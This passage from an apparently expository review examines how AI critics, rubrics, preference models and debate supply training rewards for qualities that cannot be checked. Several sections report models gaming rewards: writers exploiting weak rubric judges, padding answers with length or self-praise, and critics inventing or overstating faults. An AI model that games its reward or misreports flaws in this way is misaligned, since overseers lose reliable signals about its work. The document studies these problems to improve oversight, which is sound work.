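A longer list of critiques is more likely to include the important fault, but also something trivial or false. In another early trial, Saunders and colleagues varied the length of the list. Evaluators found 0.74 critiques per answer with no help, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques, and 1.31 when they saw eight. The researchers acknowledged that some of the extra critiques were nitpicks.

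McAleese and colleagues studied this trade-off with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they trained to criticise computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that a model had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then compared four critiques of the same program and recorded whether each one mentioned the inserted bug, missed any severe problem, contained a nitpick or contained a fake problem. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and trained CriticGPT to score well with it.

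Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but contained more nitpicks and inventions. Critics that invented bugs more often also tended to catch more real ones. McAleese and colleagues found a way to choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic. A search generates 28 candidate critiques of a program and keeps the one with the highest value of

score = r + λn

where r is the reward model's score for the critique, n is the number of passages it comments on, and λ sets how much length counts. Suppose a short critique has r = 1.0 and two comments, and a long one has r = 0.4 and five comments. If λ is 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If λ is 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers said they didn't know which balance would be best for training, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection for each setting.

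Contractors working alone raised far fewer nitpicks and fake problems than any model did, but they missed more bugs. When they edited CriticGPT's critiques, they were about as thorough as CriticGPT and raised fewer spurious complaints. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. CriticGPT was better at finding bugs, and the contractors helped mainly by filtering its comments. This filtering is expensive, though, because contractors took about fifty minutes to write a critique.

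Filtering is harder when a critique is true but trivial. CriticGPT found the real security flaw in the /safedir program, but also objected that the program opened files only for reading, though the request hadn't asked for anything else. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic sometimes overstates how serious an issue is, and it does so in some of its comments on that program.

Contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than about whether it was thorough or contained a nitpick. When they compared critiques of ordinary faulty code and had no bug description to refer to, they often disagreed about which critique was better overall. Agreement depended on having a specific fault to look for, even though code is one of the easiest kinds of text to check.

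In the same paper, the researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first evaluator had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another evaluator reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24 per cent of these cases, the evaluator said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second evaluator gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of the "flawless" answers.

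These percentages have different bases, because the 24 per cent applies only to answers that the critic had flagged. If the critic had flagged a quarter of all answers, its successes would have amounted to 6 per cent of the total, the same as a second reading without critiques, but evaluators would have reread only a quarter as many answers. In the other 76 per cent of flagged answers, the complaint didn't lower the rating by much. Those complaints could have been invented, minor or matters of taste, and the researchers don't report how many were of each kind.

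Critics can also fail when the fault is objective but hard to find. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and asked them to pick the correct one within 20 minutes without running any code. Critiques from an early critic didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspected this was because it had taken many attempts to produce such convincing wrong solutions, while the critic made only one attempt.

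Models have improved greatly since CriticGPT, and better ones should invent fewer faults. But they may not make fewer defensible complaints about emphasis and style, since a more capable critic can produce more of them.

### What taste critiques do to the reward

An invented example shows how much harm complaints about taste can do. Suppose a model writes two summaries of a council's minutes, one accurate and one that reverses the result of a vote. A critic looks only for factual errors, and the evaluator upholds its critique of the reversed vote 60 per cent of the time. A summary passes, earning a reward of 1, if the evaluator upholds no critiques, and otherwise earns 0. The accurate summary always passes and the false one passes 40 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.60.

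Now the critic adds eight complaints about taste, such as that the opening is dull or the tone too formal. The evaluator upholds each one 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others and regardless of the summary's quality. The chance that it rejects all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The accurate summary therefore passes 43 per cent of the time and the false one 0.4 × 0.43, or 17 per cent. The gap has fallen to about 0.26, even though the critic finds the error as often as before.

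| Taste critiques | Accurate summary passes | False summary passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

In general, if d is the chance that the evaluator upholds a critique of the real error and q is the chance that no other critique succeeds, the gap is

q − (1 − d)q = dq

A longer list of critiques is worthwhile if it raises d by a larger factor than it lowers q. For misleading answers, help raised d from 0.27 to 0.45. If invalid critiques fall on answers at random, averaging 0.23 per answer without help and 0.39 with it, help lowers the chance that an answer receives none from e^−0.23, or 0.79, to e^−0.39, or 0.68. The gap therefore rises from about 0.21 to 0.30, so help would have improved the reward. This rough estimate assumes that accurate answers attract invalid critiques as often as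 misleading ones do. It also leaves out valid critiques that rest on taste, which nobody counted, and concerns flaws that people had made severe on purpose.

Random noise slows training but doesn't change what the model learns. In the example, it takes about nine times as many verdicts to tell the two summaries apart with the same confidence when the eight taste critiques are included. Replacing the pass mark with a count of upheld critiques helps only a little. The false summary then averages 0.6 more upheld critiques than the accurate one, with or without the taste critiques. But if training favours whichever summary has fewer upheld critiques and breaks ties at random, it favours the accurate one 80 per cent of the time without the taste critiques and 67 per cent of the time with them.

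Weighting the critiques by severity would help more. On the scale Saunders and colleagues used, a major fault counts about four times as much as a minor one. If the evaluator marks the reversed vote as major and every complaint about taste as minor, the accurate summary again wins almost 80 per cent of the time. This requires evaluators to agree about severity, and in the audit of AI papers they often didn't.

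The effect is worse when taste critiques favour one style. Suppose all eight are complaints about plain writing, which a colourful summary never attracts. A plain, accurate summary still passes 43 per cent of the time, but a colourful summary that gets the result of the vote backwards passes 40 per cent of the time, because only the critique about the vote can make it fail. The reward now barely distinguishes an accurate summary from a false one. Collecting more verdicts would only measure the evaluators' dislike of plain prose more precisely. Training would make the summaries more colourful, and the evaluators might well regard this as an improvement.

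### Critics trained on the revisions they produce

Some researchers avoid asking evaluators to uphold or reject each critique. They score a critique by whether the text improves when the writer acts on it. In Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, the score is called critique utility:

CU(c) = P(y ≻ y₀)

Here y₀ is the original text, y is a revision the writer makes after reading the critique c, and ≻ means a judge prefers the text on the left. For each critique, the writer made five revisions. A judge model compared each revision with the original twice, once in each order, and a tie counted as half a win. If the judge preferred the revision in seven of the ten comparisons, called two ties and preferred the original once, the critique's utility would be 0.8.

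Yu and colleagues trained critics this way on dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. On 200 responses, they compared one of these critics with two critics without this training and a third trained on a model's preferences between critiques. People preferred the new critic's critiques to those of the first two by 31 and 50.5 percentage points, but to those of the third by only 8.5. When the same people compared revisions based on the critiques, the new critic led all three by about 20 points. Training on preferences between critiques had produced critiques that people liked better but that didn't lead to better revisions. These critiques were often thorough, but their suggestions tended to be vague and they sometimes identified the wrong problem.

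A text can also improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* describes an experiment that separates these effects on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks where a model scores each text out of 100. A writer that revised its texts without a critique gained 0.97 points. It gained 1.01 with a generic critique and 0.55 with a specific critique of a different text. When the trained critic critiqued the text being revised, the writer gained 2.78. Most of the improvement came from the critique's specific comments on that text.

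The researchers trained this critic with a reward called TAIScore. A judge model reads the request, the original, the critique and the revision, then gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved and whether the text still satisfies the request. The researchers also trained the writer to prefer revisions that improved on its first versions.

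This raised the writer's WritingBench score from 72.33 to 75.96, and alternating the training of the critic and the writer raised it to 76.72. An untrained critic with fifteen times as many parameters raised it to only 75.41. Three students compared texts for 50 of the prompts without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the writer trained with the new critic's help on 42 prompts, the original writer on three, and neither on five. In research reports, the writer covered 76.1 per cent of the reference points, up from 71.9 per cent.

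Critics can therefore improve open-ended writing, at least by the standards of the judge models and a few readers. But TAIScore doesn't distinguish an error from a matter of taste. A critique that tells the writer to open the council summary with an image of the river would earn a high score if the judge considered the plain opening a weakness and liked the revision. Replacing the judge with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different company, led to the same choice of best critique for 89.5 per cent of prompts. So the reward doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but two models can share a taste. Neither of these studies tested whether critiques help evaluators judge a text more accurately, the question behind the 2022 experiment.

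Training on revisions can also make a critic too cautious or too eager. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes both problems in tasks with right and wrong answers. Critics rewarded only through the writer's two attempts learned to encourage the writer to keep its answer. Adding a reward for corrected answers made them more aggressive, which risked turning correct answers into wrong ones. Evaluators can detect that kind of harm with an answer key, but they may have no way to detect it when a critic persuades a writer to replace a good plain opening with a colourful one.

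### When every text has a critic

The pass mark in the council example is based on the assumption that a good enough text would survive every critique. As Saunders and colleagues warned, there may be no such text when evaluators' preferences differ.

Suppose 30 per cent of evaluators would uphold a complaint about a plain opening, a different 30 per cent would uphold one about a colourful opening, and the rest accept both. If one evaluator's verdict is enough to fail a text, a panel of five will pass either opening only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), and a panel of twenty almost never will. A larger panel is more likely to catch an error such as a reversed vote, but it is also more likely to include someone who objects on taste. If a panel of five decides by majority instead, each opening passes about 84 per cent of the time. Majority voting works here because neither preference has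 a majority. If 60 per cent of evaluators disliked plain openings, their taste would usually decide the verdict.

A writer can also respond to differing preferences by avoiding anything that might provoke an objection. A model trained to withstand every critique might learn to write openings that are neither plain nor colourful, which draw no strong objections but which nobody enjoys. None of the experiments described here tested for this.

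Saunders and colleagues replied that each person can pick the critiques that matter to them, and that developers can fit a model to those choices. On this view, one reader can select a complaint about a dull opening and another can ignore it, so developers needn't filter it out as noise.

The reply is convincing for a writing assistant that serves one person, but less so for a model that serves millions, because somebody still has to decide how to combine their choices. The critic may also shape the preferences it is supposed to reveal. In the 2022 experiment, evaluators took most of their critiques from the list and rarely edited them. Some had probably overlooked those faults and were glad of the help, but others may have accepted complaints that would never have bothered them. Researchers could test this by showing different evaluators different lists of critiques of the same text. If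 the evaluators' stated preferences followed the lists, their choices would reflect the critic's influence as much as their own taste.

Letting each reader choose also makes sense only for matters of taste. A reader who doesn't care about the council vote might ignore the critique that the summary reverses the result, and the model would learn that the error doesn't matter.

Some disagreements arise because evaluators miss a fact, and critiques could help to resolve them. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a summary containing a slur that some evaluators don't recognise. If a critique explains the word, the evaluators might then agree. When evaluators disagree about whether an opening is dull, a critique tells them nothing new because they have already read the opening. Comparing how far verdicts converge after evaluators read a critique could therefore help to distinguish missed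 facts from differences in taste, although verdicts might also converge because the critique was persuasive.

### Faults that a model can detect but not name

Critiques can also fail because the critic says too little. A model may recognise a poor text but be unable to say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues called the difference between these abilities the discriminator-critique gap. A discriminator is a model that judges whether a text is good without giving reasons.

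To measure it, the researchers had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. The first was to take the answer that the model considered less likely to contain a flaw. The second was to have the model critique each answer, have a person judge whether each critique was valid and how severe it was, and take the answer that fared better under these judgments. People then judged the quality of the chosen answers. A perfect chooser would win 75 per cent of comparisons with the model's first answer, because half the time it would choose that same answer, a tie, counted as half a win, and half the time it would choose a better one.

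For summaries, selecting answers by the model's unexplained judgement gave better results than selecting them with the help of its critiques. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their unexplained judgement also improved, so the gap stayed about the same. Giving the person eight critiques of each answer instead of one helped, but still seemed to fall short of the unexplained judgement. The unexplained judgement also gave better results on a logic puzzle, but critiques gave better results on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

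One explanation is that the model detects faults it can't put into words, such as a flat rhythm or a misplaced emphasis. Spangher and colleagues similarly found that written criteria captured only part of what a trained model could predict about people's choices. But the discriminator may also judge an answer correctly without detecting any fault, by relying on clues unrelated to quality. Saunders and colleagues suggested that it might recognise a particular evaluator's writing style and have learned that this person's answers tend to attract more criticism.

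Later evidence suggests that the gap is a poor measure of what a model knows. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, the critics caught the bug about 54 per cent of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training discriminators isn't enough to find out what a model knows.

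The gap matters for training because a reward based on critiques can penalise only the faults that the critic names. If a model writes lifeless prose and no critic can explain what makes it lifeless, evaluators will have no critique to uphold, and the prose will go unpenalised. Using the discriminator's score as the reward would penalise such prose, if the discriminator really detects it. But the score comes with no explanation to check, so an evaluator couldn't tell whether the discriminator had detected lifeless prose or only the style of someone whose answers usually receive low ratings.

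## Ways to train on qualities that cannot be checked

Training needs a reward score for every text, even when nobody can prove which of two texts is better. Developers have tried to get that score from written criteria, from people's choices between texts, from the choices of one person or group, and from debates between models. They could also base the reward only on critiques that pass a check, and leave the rest for people to judge.

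### Scoring a text against a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions in medicine and science. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The model in training wrote sixteen answers to the question, and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria each answer met. The reward for an answer was

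r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k·c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The rubrics worded pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer earned that weight by not making the mistake.

Here is how a rubric of this kind might score two summaries of the council minutes.

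| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the council rejected the bridge | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Gives the vote as seven to four | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| States that the council will repair the old bridge | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Opens in an engaging way | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids claims that the minutes contradict | 0.9 | Met | Not met |

Summary A scores 2.6 out of 3.6, or 0.72. Summary B scores 2.7, or 0.75, so it ranks higher even though it contains a false claim, perhaps that the vote was held in private.

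An evaluator can check four of these criteria against the minutes. "Opens in an engaging way" is still a matter of taste, though the judge's "yes" or "no" hides that. The evaluator also can't use the minutes to determine how much weight a false claim deserves. If the weight were 1.5 instead of 0.9, Summary A would score 0.76 and Summary B 0.64. A rubric can therefore let an evaluator check whether a text meets a criterion, but whoever writes the rubric still has to judge whether it is the right criterion and how much it should count.

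Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a simpler reward, the judge's rating of the answer from 1 to 10. Rubrics improved the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, by up to 31 per cent, and on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions by up to 7 per cent. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

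In the version that did best overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula. With this approach, developers don't have to choose exact weights, but an evaluator can't trace the reward to particular criteria.

In a further experiment on HealthBench questions, the trained model scored 34.8 per cent with physicians' rubrics and 35.9 per cent with rubrics that a model had written from reference answers. Without reference answers, it scored 32.0 per cent with model-written rubrics and 23.9 per cent with the simple rating. Most of the benefit of expertise apparently came from having a good answer to work from.

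### HealthBench and the judges who apply it

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is probably the best-known test that uses expert rubrics. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 health conversations and their criteria. Leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower.

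GPT-4.1 judges whether the criteria are met. The usual measure of its agreement with physicians is macro F1, which averages how well it identifies met and unmet criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, where 1 is perfect. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) compares this with physicians' agreement with each other, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the conversation's theme. The judge therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

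Physicians disagreed about roughly 22.5 per cent of cases, which limits the score that any judge could reach. Differences in rubric design explained only 3.6 to 6.9 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and the physicians' specialties didn't help explain it. About 82 per cent of the variation was specific to the case, so better-worded rubrics would probably not remove most of the disagreement. Spangher and colleagues mention a similar finding about food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60 per cent of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

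### How models exploit a rubric

In the main comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged responses both during training and in the HealthBench test, so part of the gain could have come from learning what this judge accepts. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice result, because those questions have an answer key.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. The researchers trained small models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, three much stronger models marked the answers against the same rubrics.

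Their measure, the exploitation rate, is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three stronger judges reject. If the training judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 10, and the stronger judges unanimously reject criteria with a total weight of 4, the rate is 40 per cent.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
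| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the stronger judges' scores had mostly stopped improving. The medical model's HealthBench score also peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain.

The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when a text met only part of a criterion, for example when a summary gave the vote but not the cost and the criterion required both. They also gave credit when a text only hinted at a required statement, or discussed the right subject without making the required claim. An evaluator could catch all of these mistakes by asking the judge for the sentence that meets the criterion. Splitting compound criteria into their parts would also help.

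A better judge can't fix a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had three strong models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. When they were given the medical rubrics, the three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

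The researchers' explanation is that rubrics mostly reward a text for what it contains. Content criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight in the rubrics they examined, and only 8.6 per cent went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but would find it almost impossible to list every way it could mislead. During training, the share of content criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. Longer answers also contained more false claims. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and models made all the overall comparisons. The researchers also trained only once for each combination of subject and judge, so they couldn't measure how much chance affected the result.

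Human-written rubrics can also miss errors that their writers didn't foresee. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model add one error, such as a wrong dose or a missed reason not to prescribe a drug, to each of a set of answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical tests. Twelve clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80 per cent of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored the original and altered answers against the test's own rubric.

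The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the original answer had a 0.599 chance of outscoring the altered one, counting a tie as half, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Rubrics scored the original higher in most pairs for only three of the thirteen kinds of error. Clinicians in the sample agreed that wrong doses matter, but rubrics were especially poor at detecting them, because a rubric's author would have to foresee which dose an answer might get wrong.

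Farrow and colleagues also tried adding a criterion for each kind of error. The judge then caught 90.6 per cent of the fabricated evidence, but it also called many genuine studies fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended. A critic has an advantage over a rubric writer here because it reads the text before deciding what to object to.

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the judge known biases to observe when a model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder to tailor answers to one rubric but can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts.

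*Rubric Dropout* detects exploitation by looking for a growing gap between the scores of the training judge and a stronger judge. A bias that stays the same throughout training won't widen this gap, and neither will one that both judges share. For example, if both judges like ornate prose and the answers become more ornate, their scores will rise together.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how probable those answers are for the same model when it can't see the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's criteria during training, the difference between the model with and without the rubric shrinks. In each run, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop. It would not reveal that the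 rubric had the wrong criteria.

### Learning from people's choices

A preference model doesn't need criteria. Its training data are pairs of texts and a record of which one people preferred. It learns to give every text a score, r, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If one opening for the council summary scores 2 and another scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time. Developers can then use the score as the reward for training a writer.

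A preference model learns from people's choices between texts. Nobody has to explain those choices, so the model can learn qualities that no rubric lists. Spangher and colleagues trained their full model on people's decisions for this reason. However, an evaluator who sees a score of 2 has nothing to check. Researchers can test how often the model agrees with people about new pairs of texts, but that doesn't show whether it was right about any particular text, or why.

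A preference model also learns surface features that correlate with people's choices. *LitBench* (2025) describes models trained to predict which of two stories readers prefer, which did better than general-purpose models. But a model trained on pairs that weren't filtered by length strongly preferred the longer story in most cases, and its accuracy levelled off at 70 per cent.

A writer trained on such a reward learns the same habits. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that preference models often favour texts that are long or that end by explaining or praising themselves. A writer trained with an ordinary score-only model produced texts about 45 per cent longer than those of a writer trained with the paper's own method, and its unnecessary explanations were about seven times as long. The praise raised the reward even though a reader can see at once that it is padding.

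*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests whether preference models can pick the better of two texts when neither has obvious errors. The researchers collected responses to creative-writing requests from twenty models and removed about 15 per cent for serious grammatical mistakes, inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. The test contains 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

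Four preference models that return only a score chose the better text 52.7 per cent of the time on average. General-purpose models, asked to choose by creativity, style and emotional effect, averaged 53.9 per cent. Since guessing gives 50 per cent, the researchers conclude that preference models mainly learn to detect objective errors.

The result supports a weaker conclusion than that. One of the four models was built to judge mathematics, so its failure is weak evidence about models trained on writing. In the results table, two of the models also have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, although removing one set would raise the average by less than a point. The very large differences between genres are also unreliable. Nearly every Chinese poetry score is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that this genre had only eleven pairs.

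Three other models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and the best of them was correct on 81.8 per cent of the English pairs. Their results ranged from 50.3 to 81.8 per cent across the two languages, although the abstract presents the top figure as the accuracy of such models in general. Writing out reasons doesn't seem to be enough by itself, because general-purpose models that reasoned at length had no consistent advantage over those that didn't. The reasons might also be hard for an evaluator to use. If a model gives "more evocative" as its reason for choosing an opening, the evaluator can't confirm that the opening is more evocative, or that this is why the model chose it.

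Better training data may help. *StoryAlign* (2026) trained a preference model on stories, and it did better than much larger models on the paper's own test. About 6,000 of the training pairs came from readers' upvotes. Another 30,000 or so paired a human story with a model's rewrite and labelled the human version as better. Such pairs are easy to produce, but they could teach a model to recognise machine prose instead of good prose, like the detection program that did well on comparisons between human and AI writing.

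### Fitting a model to a person or group

A single preference model can't represent two opposite tastes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal replies and another who prefers casual ones. A model trained on both users' choices gives the two replies nearly equal scores, just as it would if neither user had a preference. The scores therefore can't be used to tell strong disagreement from indifference.

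One solution is to train a separate model for each person. *The Reader is the Metric* does this for creative writing. For every pair of texts a reader has rated, it subtracts one text's measured features from the other's. In the earlier example, the plain opening scored 0.5 more than the colourful one for brevity and 0.6 less for vividness, so the difference is (0.5, −0.6). This difference is labelled "preferred" for Ann, who preferred the plain opening, and "not preferred" for Ben. A program then learns from many such differences which features each reader likes. Pairs help because most readers rate only a few texts, and ten rated texts provide up to 45 pairs.

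Another solution is to learn a small set of basic reward functions that everyone shares and give each person their own weights for them, as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does. Each person's reward is then a weighted sum like the earlier one for brevity and vividness, except that training also determines what each function measures. The paper proposes using these personal models as a jury, so that disagreements remain visible until somebody decides how to count the votes. So far, only a proof of concept has been built.

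The clearest recent result is for images. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) tests a predictor of personal preferences on pairs of images that people disagreed about. A model that gives each image the same score for everyone can do no better than chance on such pairs. The personal predictor was right 61.4 per cent of the time for people whose earlier choices it had learned from, and 55.2 per cent for new people. Personal taste was therefore predictable, but only to a limited extent.

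Ratings of text may be harder to predict. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained models to predict people's ratings of personalised replies, but the predictions correlated with the ratings at only about 0.3. Strong general-purpose models did about as well. The trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and the paper notes that the right judge of a personalised reply is the person it was written for.

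A reward model can also predict disagreement among readers without identifying who disagrees. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes one that predicts a distribution of ratings for a text instead of a single number. If half the readers would give an opening 2 out of 10 and half would give it 8, an ordinary reward model might predict 5, which no reader would give. This model can predict two peaks, and it did so more often for texts on which human ratings diverged. A developer could treat two peaks as a warning not to train on the average.

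Neither personal models nor readers' choices of critiques can separate taste from error. If Ben never checks summaries against the minutes, his model may learn to overlook the errors he misses as well as to match his taste.

### Letting models argue both sides

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. A false claim should be harder to defend when an opponent is looking for its weaknesses. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps people whose existing beliefs might mislead them.

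A study comparing AI debate with a single AI adviser recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical. The judges assessed 121 claims about the disease that experts had already labelled true or false based on scientific papers. For each claim, a judge gave a first verdict and then either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate it or talked to one copy that argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. Each format had 448 sessions of three rounds, and judges could question the models, which had access to reference sources.

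| Judges | Debate, before and after | Single adviser, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% correct | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate gave a clear advantage overall and among mainstream judges, but the 4.7-point advantage among sceptical judges could have been due to chance. Judges who saw a debate also estimated their chances of being right more realistically, though they were still overconfident. Mainstream judges changed a correct verdict to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates.

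The harm a lone adviser could do matters for critique-based oversight because an evaluator often hears from only one critic. When a judge's first verdict was right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3 per cent of the time. A critic who objects to an accurate sentence is in much the same position as that adviser. Letting the writer model reply with its own quotation from the source might prevent some mistaken verdicts. But the adviser in this comparison was wrong half the time, which is unusually bad, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of debate over an ordinary adviser.

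Models could also serve as judges. A model with a persona based on a human judge's background and beliefs was 78.5 per cent accurate after debates, compared with 69.8 per cent without a persona. Using models as judges would save time for human judges, who spent about eleven minutes on each claim.

Every claim in the study had a known answer, so it doesn't show that debate works for matters of taste. In a debate about whether the council summary's opening is dull, neither side could cite a document that would settle the question. One of them might point out something the judge had overlooked, such as a house style that requires plain openings. Otherwise the model that argued better would win, and a reward based on the verdict would train models to be persuasive. Rahman and colleagues could tell whether judges were reaching better verdicts or only being persuaded because experts had already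 labelled the claims.

Debate seems more promising for arguments whose strength is disputed. The people who rated critiques of philosophical positions agreed more after discussion, mostly because their disagreements had come from reading the same text differently. Debaters could bring out such differences sooner. Researchers would still need a separate test of whether debate had improved the judges' verdicts or only made them agree.

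### Sorting critiques before they reach the reward

Critique-based oversight could also treat critiques differently depending on whether they can be checked. The critic would have to name a passage, a standard and a witness, and the evaluator would check the critique. An upheld critique would lower the writer's reward according to its severity, and a rejected one would lower the critic's. A critique that no check could settle would leave the reward unchanged and go to a person as advice.

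Critiques would be sorted by whether they pass a check, so the evaluator wouldn't have to decide in advance whether a critique is objective, which the experts who labelled peer reviews could barely agree on. Marro and colleagues already record complaints about style separately in their scheme for mathematics.

None of the studies discussed here trained a writer in this way and compared it with one trained on all its critiques together. The closest evidence comes from Farrow and colleagues, who added a separate fact-check to 380 pairs of answers where the rubric had given the original and the altered version the same score. A simplified version of SAFE picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7 per cent of cases and called it unsupported in 87.5 per cent of those, so it caught about 78 per cent of the errors the rubric had missed. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3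 per cent of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been false, since nobody had verified the originals, but it wouldn't be safe to count every flag as an objective flaw in a training reward.

Even if every check is right, penalising only checkable faults can't improve the prose once a model's drafts all pass, because a lifeless summary then earns the same reward as a graceful one. It may even make the prose worse, since a model can avoid errors by saying less, like the one whose biographies averaged fewer than one claim each. Developers can add criteria for coverage to prevent this, but when Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical models that way, the answers became longer and less relevant as well as more complete. Spangher and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a measure which omits part of the goal can leave matters worse than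 not optimising at all.

The approaches could therefore work better in combination, because each one leaves something different unverified.

| Response | What the reward comes from | What an evaluator can verify | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or not met | Whether the text meets each concrete criterion | Whether the criteria and weights are right, and any fault they omit |
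| Preference model | A score learned from many people's choices | How often the model predicts new choices | Why it prefers a particular text |
| Personal or group model | A score learned from that person's or group's choices | How often it predicts their new choices | Whether they overlooked an error |
| Debate | A judge's verdict on two opposing cases | The facts and quotations that each side cites | The verdict, if the dispute is about taste |
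| Sorted critiques | Critiques that an evaluator has upheld by a check | Every fault that lowers the reward | Any quality that no checkable critique covers |

One approach is to use checked critiques to exclude drafts and a preference model to rank the rest. Suppose a preference model scores an accurate but flat summary at 4, an accurate and lively one at 7, and a lively one that reports a vote's result backwards at 9. If each upheld critique subtracts one point, the false summary still wins with 8. Subtracting three points would put the accurate, lively summary first, but a false summary that scored 11 would still beat it. Excluding every draft with an upheld major fault avoids this problem because a high preference score can no longer make up for the error.

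A rule like that needs reliable checks and sensible grades of severity. If a single flag were enough to exclude a draft, a fact-checker like the one in the medical study could remove more than half of the drafts, and a misspelt street name could eliminate the best summary. The preference model would still score longer or more ornate drafts higher among those that remained, so developers would also need to control for length and ornament.

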